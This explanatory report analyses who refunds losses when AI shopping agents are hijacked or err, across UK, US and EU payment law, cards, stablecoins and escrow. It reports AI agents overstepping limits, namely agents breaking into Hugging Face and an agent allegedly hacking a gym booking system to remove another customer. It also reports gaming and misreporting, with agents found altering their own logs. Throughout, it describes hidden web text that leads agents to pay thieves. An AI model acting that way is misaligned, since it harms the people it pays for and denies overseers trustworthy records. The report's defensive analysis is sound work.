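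That difference used to be what usually decided whether victims got their money back. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a woman to send £700,000 of family savings abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must carry out its customer's clear instructions, even if the customer was tricked into giving them.

Suppose that hidden text on a supplier's page leads the café's agent to send £900 to a thief's account. The owner had agreed that the agent could pay suppliers, so the bank can argue that this wasn't card theft. But nobody tricked the owner into paying, either. RUSI concludes that such a payment may be too authorised to be refunded as theft and involve too little human decision to be refunded as a scam.

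### What the café's owner consented to

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. Regulation 67, *Consent and withdrawal of consent*, allows payers to consent in advance, in any form agreed with the bank. A payment made by an agent can therefore be authorised even if the agent's owner did not approve it individually.

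It is less clear how far advance consent extends. RUSI contrasts an agent that may pay existing suppliers at verified bank details with one that may choose whom to pay. If the café gave the first kind of permission, a payment to a stranger's account falls outside it and looks unauthorised. If the owner told the agent to settle whatever invoices arrived, the bank has the better argument that the payment was authorised. A signed mandate could prove which permission the owner gave, but consent under the Regulations depends on the procedure agreed with the bank, so a limit the bank never saw may do little to show that a payment was unauthorised.

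Regulation 75 gives the café some help. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly, and a record that somebody used the right login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. This helps customers whose agents have been hijacked, because those payments will be made with the genuine login.

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must return the £900 by the end of the next business day. It can deduct up to £35 in some cases of stolen or misused credentials, but not if the café could not have noticed the theft or misuse before the payment. The café loses its refund if it waits more than 13 months to report the payment, or if it was grossly negligent with its security details. The bank would have an obvious argument for gross negligence if the owner had pasted the café's online banking password into an agent's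 chat window.

The Regulations also contain a right that might apply when an agent overspends. A payer who authorises a shop to collect a payment without fixing the exact amount can claim a refund within eight weeks if the amount is more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending. An owner who let an agent buy "a grinder" by card never fixed the amount. The right would not help if £900 was a normal price for a grinder and the café had bought similar equipment before.

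*Philipp* may also help the café. The Supreme Court distinguished a customer who has been tricked from one whose representative is stealing from them. If a bank has good reason to suspect that a director is emptying a company's account, it must check before paying, because the instruction may not really be the company's. The same doubt arises when a thief has chosen the payee for an AI agent's payment, even though the agent is not a dishonest director. In practice, though, one £900 payment to a new account would seldom make a bank suspicious.

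### Britain's refunds for people who were tricked

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of APP fraud. The main terms are:

- The victim must be a consumer, a charity or a microenterprise, which has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million. Many cafés qualify.
- The money must have gone from one UK account to another by bank transfer. Cards, cryptocurrency and payments abroad do not count.
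- The Payment Systems Regulator set a maximum of £85,000 per claim in PSR's *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement* (2024).
- The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, according to FF News.
- The bank should normally pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half.
- The bank can refuse if the victim took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning.

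The regulator had first chosen a maximum of £415,000, but trade bodies lobbied for the lower figure, arguing that it would cover about 99.7% of claims. City AM's *Regulator confirms U-turn on maximum amount banks must refund fraud victims* reports that the consumer group Which? accused the regulator of having "caved into a lobbying campaign". The change in the maximum doesn't affect the café's claim for a £900 grinder, for which it would receive at least £800.

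The café may fall outside the refund rules' definition, which requires a fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring the money. The Fraud Act covers lies told to machines, but the refund rules have no similar provision. A bank could therefore accept that the café authorised the payment but argue that nobody deceived the café, because the thief dealt only with its software. The two positions are consistent, so the café could lose on both.

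The café has a decent reply, because "consumer" in these rules includes charities and small companies, and an organisation can only be deceived through whoever acts on its behalf. If sending a false invoice to a company's bookkeeper counts as deceiving the company, it is not obvious why the company should lose its refund when software does the bookkeeper's job. "Manipulate" is also a wider word than "deceive", since people manipulate machines as well as each other, though on a strict reading the thief still has to manipulate the consumer.

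Changing the rule may not need a new Act. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the regulator to create the scheme, refers to payments made "subsequent to fraud or dishonesty", without the condition that someone was deceived, so the regulator could probably add a sentence about software. Meanwhile, the café could take a refusal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable and isn't limited to the letter of the rules.

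The scheme also doesn't cover ordinary disputes with sellers. It is fraud if a supplier's manager planned from the start to take the money and send nothing. But if a genuine supplier's agent overstated the motor's power without being told to, the bank would probably call it a private dispute and refund nothing.

British lenders have reimbursed £173 million in APP fraud claims under the new regime (The Paypers, *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*). Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes research which found that the scheme had strengthened banks' incentives to prevent fraud, but that its limits and exceptions made results for victims inconsistent. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, which would be a good opportunity to say whether deceiving a customer's agent counts.

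### Is software a "person" in American law?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which contains its detailed rules, protect only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes, so they would not help an American café. Under the commercial law of most states, a business usually bears the loss if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

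Consider instead an American who asks an agent to buy a $1,200 grinder for their kitchen, from their bank account. Hidden text diverts the money. Regulation E calls a transfer unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

However, if a consumer gives someone a card, code or other "access device", that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the consumer is fully liable even if, for example, a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade association of American retail banks, warns that consumers may likewise have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

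However, the exception refers to a *person*, which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, such as a company. An AI agent is neither, so the exception seems not to cover it, which would help the consumer. But the general rule also requires a person to have initiated the transfer, so it matters who did.

| Who initiated the transfer? | Reasoning | Must the bank refund it? |
|---|---|---|
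| The consumer | The agent is a tool, like a banking app | No |
| The agent | Software is neither a human being nor an organisation | The definition rules this out |
| The agent's provider | It is a company, and the consumer gave it access to the account | No, unless the consumer had already told the bank to cut it off |
| The thief | The thief chose the payee and had no authority | Yes |

The last answer is the most convincing in a hijacking. The consumer never gave the thief access to anything, and the official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief got the access device by fraud or robbery. A bank would reply that the thief only wrote text on a web page and that the consumer's agent made the transfer. No court appears to have ruled on this.

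If the agent simply makes a mistake, there is no thief in the picture. Either the consumer initiated the transfer or the provider did, and neither answer produces a refund. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, complains that Regulation E has no place for a shopper who asked for something inexpensive and got something expensive. (Suresh works for the payment processor Worldpay, which serves merchants.)

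How the agent gets access may also matter. A consumer who types a card number into a chat has plainly given it to someone. ChatGPT Wallet hides the card number from the agent, so a lawyer could argue that the consumer never gave the agent an access device. The bank would then say that the consumer had initiated the payment personally.

If the consumer wins that argument and no card or code was lost or stolen, they owe nothing, provided they report the problem within 60 days of receiving the statement. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate and must usually credit the money provisionally if it needs longer. Consumers who were tricked by a fraudster into making the transfer themselves have no comparable right. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, has long wanted Congress to change that.

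### The European Union

EU law uses the same basic distinction. Under the current directive, PSD2, a bank must refund unauthorised payments, and the customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss. Customers who are tricked into making a transfer have no general right to a refund.

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication, which means the payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, that approval has to cover a specific amount and a specific payee. This would protect the café from a thief who wanted to change the account number later. But when an agent starts shopping while its owner is busy, the payee and price are not yet known, and Suresh notes that the rules as written can block its purchases. Shops can avoid this problem by having the customer approve a series of future charges, but that removes the check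 that would have caught the thief.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. If a Dublin café's agent tried to pay "Catering Supplies Ltd" using a thief's account number, the café should get a warning. That would help only if ordinary code stopped the payment or the agent acted on the warning, as a human bookkeeper might by phoning the supplier.

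In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new regulation to replace most of PSD2's rules. A bank will have to refund a consumer tricked by someone impersonating the bank, provided the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The refund would not cover businesses, or consumers tricked by someone impersonating a catering supplier.

Another part of the agreement looks more promising for agents because it treats a payment as unauthorised when a fraudster initiates or changes it. Hidden text that replaces the supplier's account number with the thief's could well fit that description. But the negotiators presumably had in mind criminals who interfere with a payment after the customer has set it up, and a bank might argue that the agent issued only one payment order and nobody changed it. Online platforms will also have to repay banks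 for some refunds if they leave up fraudulent content after being told about it, which could give shops and marketplaces a reason to remove hidden text quickly. The regulation will not apply until after a transition period.

### Why cards give the best protection

A chargeback reverses a card payment under the network's own rules. It usually works like this:

1. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card.
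2. The bank picks the reason that fits, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and claims the money back from the seller's bank.
3. The seller can accept the claim or send evidence, such as proof of delivery.
4. If the two banks cannot agree, the card network decides.

The deadline is often 120 days. An agent's principal, such as the café, can claim for goods that never arrived even if it fully authorised the payment. Suppose the hidden text sends the café's agent to the thief's own web shop, where it enters the card details and "buys" a grinder. The café can claim because the grinder never arrives, without having to argue about whether it consented. If the thief has vanished with the money, the thief's payment processor normally bears the loss, so processors have a good reason to check whom they let accept cards.

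Some cardholders also have rights by statute. In Britain, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract when the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. It covers individuals, as well as some sole traders and small partnerships, but not companies. A sole trader whose supplier lied about a motor could claim from the card company instead of the supplier.

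American law also gives credit card users stronger rights than debit card users, especially over goods that they refused or that did not arrive as agreed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a bankers' conference in November said the two types of card give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. An agent that chooses between a stored credit card and a stored debit card may therefore change its user's legal position without anyone intending it.

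According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the main card networks all voluntarily give cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, which is more than federal law requires, and fund this protection from the fees merchants pay to accept cards.

The networks promise less about agents specifically. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes payment tokens tied to particular agents and a label on agents' purchases that lets banks apply different risk rules to them. The label should eventually make it easier to measure how often agents' purchases end in disputes, but it does not by itself give customers new grounds for a claim.

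Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* explains that the people handling a dispute can use a record of what the customer wanted as evidence to resolve it, while seeing only the details they need. The record would help an honest customer prove that the agent broke a price limit, and would equally help a shop defeat a claim from a customer who agreed to the price and later regretted it.

American Express went further in April 2026, when it launched a kit for developers together with Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which Suresh describes as a commitment to back cardholders' purchases made by registered agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls it the first protection of its kind from a card scheme. American Express had already promised in general terms, in *Shaping the Future of Agentic Commerce* (November 2025), to extend its usual "trust, security, and service" to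 purchases by agents. The company is well placed to offer such protection because it often issues the card as well as running the network, so it can decide for itself to absorb a loss.

The cover applies only to registered agents, so a café that used an unregistered one would be protected only by the ordinary rules. Suresh also objects that the cover protects the cardholder but doesn't settle what the merchant has to pay when the dispute is about the agent's behaviour rather than fraud. If an agent buys a filter-coffee grinder for an espresso café, for example, the supplier has done nothing wrong and has already shipped the machine.

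No card network has yet changed its general rules on who bears the loss when an agent is involved. Suresh considers outright fraud reasonably well covered. If the agent authenticated properly and the network issued the token correctly, the cardholder's bank generally carries the risk of fraud, as it does for other purchases of that kind. Disputes are harder to settle when customers claim that their agent misunderstood them. Without a signed record of the instructions, such a case is "a coin flip", and banks tend to favour their own customers. This hurts honest sellers, because a dishonest buyer can easily claim that "my agent went rogue".

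### Stablecoins: no reversal unless someone builds one

The same purchase works differently through x402, the stablecoin payment protocol. The seller's server sends a price, the type of coin it accepts and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, and a payment service checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The coins move within seconds, and the server then provides what the agent ordered.

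Nobody in this process is responsible for reversing payments. The seller can return the money by making a new payment, but a thief is unlikely to do so. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins at a particular address, which stops a thief from spending them but does not return them to the victim. A thief can also exchange the coins for something else within minutes, before they are frozen. The Bankrbot attacker, for example, sold the stolen tokens almost at once.

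The law currently gives people who pay in stablecoins little help getting their money back. Britain's refund scheme for people tricked into making payments does not cover cryptocurrency. In January 2025, the American consumer finance regulator proposed treating some stablecoin accounts like bank accounts under Regulation E, but it withdrew the proposal that May. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower costs will move customers to stablecoins without the customers noticing which protections they have lost.

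Paying in stablecoins would often look sensible to an agent that compared only average losses. Suppose a supplier offers £10 off for paying this way, and one order in 500 ends in theft. The average loss on a £900 grinder is then £1.80, which is less than the discount. But a café that loses £900 cannot spread the loss over 500 orders as a bank can. By paying this way, the café also gives up the right to a chargeback if a genuine grinder arrives broken.

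### Escrow and its judge

Blockchain developers' main substitute for a refund is to delay the payment. The draft escrow standard ERC-8183 has three roles: a client who pays, a provider who does the work and an evaluator who judges it. In the café's purchase, the provider would be the supplier, and the steps would be as follows:

1. The café's agent creates a job for one grinder, names the evaluator and sets an expiry date.
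2. The café pays £900 in stablecoins into a program on the blockchain.
3. The supplier delivers and submits its proof.
4. The evaluator marks the job as complete, which releases the money to the supplier, or rejects it, which returns the money to the café.
5. If nothing has happened by the expiry date, the café can take its money back.

This restores a delay in which somebody can notice a problem. But a card dispute has several stages, with an outside body at the end, while the evaluator's decision here is final, so the protection depends on who the evaluator is.

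A corrupt evaluator could approve an empty box and share the money with the thief. Suppose evaluators charge 1% of each job, which is £9 on a £900 grinder, and the thief offers half of the £900. Refusing is the better business decision only if the evaluator expects that accepting would lose them more than 50 future jobs of that size. As with sellers' reputations, the threat of losing future work is a poor deterrent if the evaluator can start again under a new name. Deterrence works better if evaluators put up deposits much larger than the jobs they judge.

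The café could require two out of three evaluators to agree. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.7%. But evaluators are often AI agents. If all three run on the same model, one piece of hidden text in the supplier's "proof of delivery" could mislead them all, in which case requiring a majority adds no protection.

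Escrow always requires trust in one side or a third party, and physical goods are even harder for it to handle. An evaluator can test a computer program that an agent has written, but to judge a grinder it has to rely on someone else's report. A courier's record proves that a box arrived, but not that it contained a working grinder. ERC-8183 lets the client act as its own evaluator, so the café owner could inspect the grinder, but a dishonest owner could then keep a working one and reject the job.

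Escrow also protects only the payments that go into it. A thief could use hidden text to tell the café's agent to skip the escrow because "this supplier offers direct payment", or to name an evaluator that the thief controls. The café's wallet therefore needs a rule, written in ordinary code, that lets it pay only into approved escrow programs with approved evaluators.

### One hijacked payment, followed three ways

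In each row below, hidden text makes the buyer's agent pay a thief for a grinder, and nobody catches the thief. The British buyer is a café that counts as a microenterprise, and it pays £900. The American buyer is a consumer and pays $1,200.

| How the agent pays | The British café | The American consumer |
|---|---|---|
| By card, at the thief's web shop | Probably all £900, through a chargeback for goods that never arrived | Probably all $1,200, through a chargeback; a credit card also brings statutory rights |
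| By bank transfer | £900 if the payment was unauthorised; £800 to £900 if the APP rules cover deceived software; otherwise nothing | $1,200 if the thief counts as having initiated the transfer; otherwise nothing |
| In stablecoins, directly to the thief | Nothing | Nothing |
| In stablecoins, through escrow | £900, less fees, if an honest evaluator rejects the job or it expires | $1,200, less fees, on the same condition |

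Only the bank transfer row's result depends on an unsettled legal question. The card row is favourable partly because the thief needed a merchant account. If the thief had instead used the café's card details to buy gift cards from an honest shop, the café would have to claim that the payment was unauthorised, since the shop delivered what the agent ordered. That claim would raise all the same arguments about consent.

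A bank may return an unauthorised payment within a day, while a contested chargeback can take months. A small café with a broken grinder may care about that delay as much as whether it gets the money back.

### What banks and regulators asked for in 2026

On 22 September 2026, six large banks published a joint report called *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. They were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes the banks on worried customers: "They are not sure whether they will be protected".

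The banks objected particularly to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and to agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The technology site iXBT reports that they also feared a surge in chargebacks for merchants. They wanted agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction. They also wanted more openness about how agents make decisions, safeguards for customers' data, freedom to choose between services, and systems that work together. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they asked for an auditable record of what the customer requested, what the customer authorised, and what happened before and after payment.

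Most of these requests are reasonable, and a record of the customer's instructions would help settle many of the disputes above. The requests also suit the banks, because a bank could much more easily argue that an agent's provider should pay if the provider had to keep that record. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, showed the same interest in October when he urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer" if they let outside agents into their accounts, as RUSI reports.

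UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, had already told regulators that liability was one of the areas where it could not tell how existing principles applied to agents. Some banks also want technology and telecoms companies to contribute to refunds, according to The Paypers, because many frauds begin on those companies' services. That argument seems stronger for agents than for ordinary scams, since the agent provider's own software makes the payment.

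American banks were less eager for new laws. The Consumer Bankers Association thought immediate legal changes were unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It preferred private rules binding developers, merchants and banks, like those of the card networks. Such rules have worked well for cards, but a card network can fine or expel members who break them, and nobody has that power over every agent provider.

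Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, asks whether a central body should require agents to have identities and whether existing payment rails can handle many small, fast payments. It also points out that payment systems are supposed to produce the same result from the same input, which banks rely on for fraud controls and legal certainty, but agents built on language models do not behave this way.

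In Britain, the Treasury was due to respond to a consultation in late 2026, and its response was expected to set a direction on agents' payments and on reforming strong customer authentication. The Payments Association's timetable puts the Financial Conduct Authority's policy statements in 2027 and 2028, so businesses may wait some time for firm rules. Card standards are moving a little faster. EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for agents' card payments on 1 September and invited comments until the end of the month, with a focus on purchases where the customer's intention has to remain valid over time.

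People agree more about who should not pay than about who should. At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that Darwinium, a fraud prevention company, surveyed 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in Britain and the United States, two-fifths of whom worked for banks or fintech companies. In the survey, 39% would hold the AI company liable, 20% the user, 14% the merchant or platform, and 11% the bank or payment processor, while 15% would split the loss according to the circumstances.

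AI companies disagree, at least in their contracts. OpenAI's terms put the responsibility on users. The company can fairly point out that users approve each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, but that justification will weaken if it lets ChatGPT buy things without their approval.

Consumer advocates tend to start from what shoppers expect. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* calls for trust, transparency and accountability to be built into the infrastructure from the start. An executive quoted by Payments Dive predicts that customers will expect similar protection whether their agents pay by card or from a bank account, and wants a clear liability framework. The protections currently differ, and most customers who expect otherwise would find out only after losing money.

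Fear of fraud may already be slowing adoption. Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* reports that only one in ten consumers are willing to let an agent complete a purchase by itself. In a Worldpay survey, half of consumers said fraud protection would make them trust agents' purchases more. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to offer refunds even where no law requires them, much as card networks did when they wanted people to stop paying in cash.

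## Finding, proving and punishing the wrong

A refund would satisfy the café's owner, but it would leave the thief with £900 and a trick that still works. To catch the thief, somebody has to notice the loss, save the records, find the account that received the money, work out who controls it, freeze any money that is left and bring a case.

### Saving the records

Suppose the owner learns of the theft a week later, when the supplier phones about an unpaid invoice. Nobody had checked earlier because the agent had recorded the order as paid. The owner can report the theft to Report Fraud, the national service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to the City of London Police, the average time to review a report, decide whether to pass it to a local force and update the victim fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026. That is much faster, but the owner should still call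 the bank first, because a British bank transfer usually arrives within seconds and a thief's agent can forward the money at once.

Evidence can disappear too. The thief can edit the review that contained the hidden text, and the provider may delete old logs or retire the model. If an agent has just lost £900, it is safer for the owner to suspend it than to delete it, because deleting it could also erase its instructions and memory. An investigator will want the page exactly as the agent received it, every action the agent took, the version of the model and the bank's own record of the payment.

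The provider holds many of these records, and the café may end up suing that same provider. Even governments have had to press for such records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office then announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and California served its own in September.

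California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A café that has lost £900 cannot issue a subpoena, and few police forces would pursue a provider this hard on its behalf.

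Even a complete log may not be reliable. Hua and colleagues note that investigators have found agents altering their own records, so an agent's account of events is not enough proof by itself. The bank's record is better evidence, and so is a log that separate software keeps and the agent cannot change.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office used records from its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of branch managers, and in 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. Applying the presumption to a language model would be especially risky, because a model can work as designed and still write something untrue.

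### Following the money

The £900 went to an account at another British bank. Banks have to check who their customers are, so the account has a name on it, but the name may be that of a "money mule", someone who lets criminals use their account. In that case the investigator has to look for the person behind the mule, perhaps through the email address used to post the review.

Agents make that search harder. Suppose the thief's own agent posted the review, recruited the mule and forwarded the money, and the thief then deleted the agent. If the thief rented it from a provider, the provider may know who paid, but there is no provider to ask if the thief ran a freely available model on a home computer. Blycha and colleagues warn that ordinary legal processes will be "overwhelmingly inadequate" for tracing an agent's conduct to a responsible person. That seems too strong for a theft that ends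 in a bank account, but fair when the conduct involves a chain of agents from several companies.

The thief may also be abroad, since fraud in Britain typically comes from overseas (National Assessment Centre, 2026). Since 2022, an agreement with the United States has let British investigators directly order American companies to hand over data in serious cases, which can include fraud. Each loss also looks minor on its own. If 100 cafés each lose £900 and report it separately, somebody has to compare the reports to discover that one person stole £90,000. A project that combines the National Crime Agency's data with banks' data sent law enforcement more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence in a year, according to the agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025/2026*.

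Freezing the money depends largely on anti-money-laundering law. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect that an account holds criminal money must report it. The bank normally needs permission before letting that money move, but an exception for small sums covers £900. The police can ask a magistrate to freeze an account only if it contains at least £1,000, which would take the money from two cafés. The café's own bank can also hold a transfer for up to four business days if it becomes suspicious before the money leaves.

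The owner could instead ask a civil court to make the bank name the account holder, but the lawyers would cost far more than £900.

If the café paid in stablecoins, anyone can follow the transfers on the blockchain, but only from one address to the next. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), Fabrizio D'Aloia, who had lost about £2.5 million in cryptocurrency to fraudsters, sued a Thai exchange that had allegedly received some of it. The High Court accepted that stablecoins are property that a victim can trace, but found that D'Aloia had not proved that the exchange received his. An agent could make tracing even harder by splitting the money among hundreds of addresses at little cost. In the Grok and Bankrbot theft, the victims reportedly got most of the money back because they had found out who the attacker was.

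### Deposits that pay out when an agent breaks a promise

Hua and colleagues propose a private form of enforcement called verifiable agent insurance, which does not require anyone to catch the thief. Suppose the café's provider promises that its agent will pay only accounts on the owner's approved list. The scheme would work like this:

1. The provider writes the promise as a rule that software can test, sets a payout of £900 and puts a reserve of £9,000 in escrow on a blockchain. It also publishes a hash of the rule, so it cannot secretly change the rule later.
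2. Separate software logs each action the agent takes, such as a payment, with its recipient and amount. After every entry, it sends the café a signed hash of the log so far. It also regularly puts hashes on the blockchain, while the provider keeps the log itself.
3. The owner notices the payment and files a challenge with a small deposit, which the provider receives if the claim fails.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which checks the log against the hashes and then tests the rule.
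5. If the agent paid an account that was not on the list, the café receives £900. It also receives £900 if the provider sends no log or one that does not match.

The last rule gives the provider a strong reason to keep good records, and it also means that a payout does not prove the agent broke its promise. Nobody has to establish whether software can be deceived or what anyone intended. Hua and colleagues apply a payment rule to the Grok and Bankrbot theft and conclude that the result would depend only on the recipient and the amount, regardless of how the attacker persuaded the agent.

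They tested the rules on recorded runs from three sets of agent tests. They also estimated what the rules would catch if agents kept better records, for example by logging a user's permission as a separate entry instead of leaving it in the conversation.

| Test | Runs with a violation | Found with existing records | Found with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not retested |
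| Customer service (τ³-bench) | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| Office work (ClawsBench) | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The café's hijacked payment belongs in the first row, where the scheme works best, because an unknown account number is easy to check. Customer service rules, by contrast, often depend on what someone said in a conversation. For the second and third rows, three language models decided which runs contained a violation. Two human reviewers checked 60 of those runs and agreed with the models on 51.

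The rules also flagged 6.7% of the runs that contained no violation, or 7.4% with better records. Because violations are rare in ordinary use, most flags at these rates would be false alarms. If a provider's customers place 10,000 orders a year and hidden text diverts 20 payments, the rules would catch about 16 of the thefts and wrongly flag about 740 honest orders. Most customers would have no reason to challenge an order that went well, but a dishonest one could search for false alarms and collect £900 for each. A provider would therefore have to write its rules much more narrowly before offering large payouts.

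The scheme assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly, the agent cannot change or bypass it, and the verifier is honest. Hua and colleagues exclude work that an agent passes to another agent without the same software, which is a serious gap when the café's shopping agent uses another company's payment agent. The rules also have to be objective, so "find a good grinder" would not qualify.

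The reserve may also run out. A £9,000 reserve covers ten payouts of £900, so if one hidden message cost 500 customers £900 each, 490 of them would have to wait for the provider to add money. A dishonest provider could also break its promise in sessions it had set up itself and claim the reserve before its customers did. The blockchain would show that the reserve was empty only after the money had gone.

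### What the authorities can do now

In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes some of these cases a priority for prosecutors. Section 4 of the order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, and any other applicable federal criminal law, against "anyone who utilizes AI" to gain illegal access to a computer or damage one, or who uses AI during such access to commit another crime.

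The order creates no new offence. If a court accepts that hijacking the café's agent with hidden text is illegal access, the order could cover a thief who does this. It does not cover a supplier whose sales agent lies about a motor, because the lie involves no illegal access.

Consumer protection law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has done so on behalf of small businesses as well as individuals. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. That power doesn't cover purchases made for a business, so it would protect somebody buying a grinder for a home kitchen but not a café buying one.

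Penalties under American state law can add up quickly. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state also wants the company to return improperly obtained money and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

British police have little idea how often criminals defraud agents. Report Fraud received 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before, and the reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. That is a 395% increase in reports, although RUSI quotes 370% from the full assessment. The police give examples such as cloned voices, fake celebrity videos and chatbots, all of which criminals used to deceive people. A café whose agent obeyed hidden text might well report this as ordinary invoice fraud, in which case the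 956 would not include it.

The other British figures do not fill the gap. The London Assembly's *The impact of AI on online fraud in London* (2026) reports that the Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated more than 4 million frauds in the year to September 2025, but the survey interviews people in their homes and leaves out businesses. The Office for National Statistics also publishes counts from three reporting bodies, which ranged from about 299,000 to 545,000 in the year to March 2025. Adding these together could count the same fraud more than once, and the Office's website includes a recommendation that the police investigate the overlap.

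The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report for 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the totals as more than 22,000 complaints and $893 million in losses, which the FBI thinks may be too low. These figures would be more useful if the reporting form included a question about whether a person or an agent made the payment.

### The closest cases so far

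No prosecutor or regulator appears to have brought a case yet over an AI agent defrauding someone, or being defrauded, in a commercial deal. The closest case involved older trading bots that followed fixed rules.

The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at MIT, took $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds. They took it from bots that profited from other people's trades. When such a bot detected that somebody was about to buy a token, it bought first, pushed up the price and sold immediately afterwards. One of the bots' operators testified, "You go to bed with $14 million, you wake up with nothing" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The brothers had found a flaw in software that most of Ethereum's transaction checkers use. According to LexisNexis, prosecutors called their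 plan a "high-speed bait-and-switch" designed to lure the bots into a trap.

The defence called the brothers' conduct an aggressive but legitimate trading strategy. DL News reports that one lawyer compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who had exploited a design flaw in the trading platform Mango Markets and was acquitted of wire fraud. The first trial ended in 2025 with a hung jury. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers because wire fraud requires deception and she found that they had not lied, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026). The brothers had falsified some data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false data did not affect how the software behaved.

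The ruling could help a thief who uses hidden text only to tell the café's agent to pay, since that thief has told no obvious lie either. The judge did not consider whether the brothers had broken any laws they were not charged under, and her decision does not bind other courts.

In another case, American prosecutors charged three men in November 2026 with using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million from companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The men allegedly imitated voices or images to persuade human employees, not AI agents, to send money. Bot Mutiny's *AI CEO Impersonation Fraud* (2026) reports that police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain, and that the extradition requests are pending. A fraud this large can justify arrests and extradition requests in several countries, but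 police are unlikely to make the same effort over £900.

California's suit against OpenAI involves agents that acted without instructions, but it concerns hacking and safety claims, and nobody lost money in a purchase. A smaller incident in Australia was closer to an ordinary transaction. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

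### Whom a punishment deters

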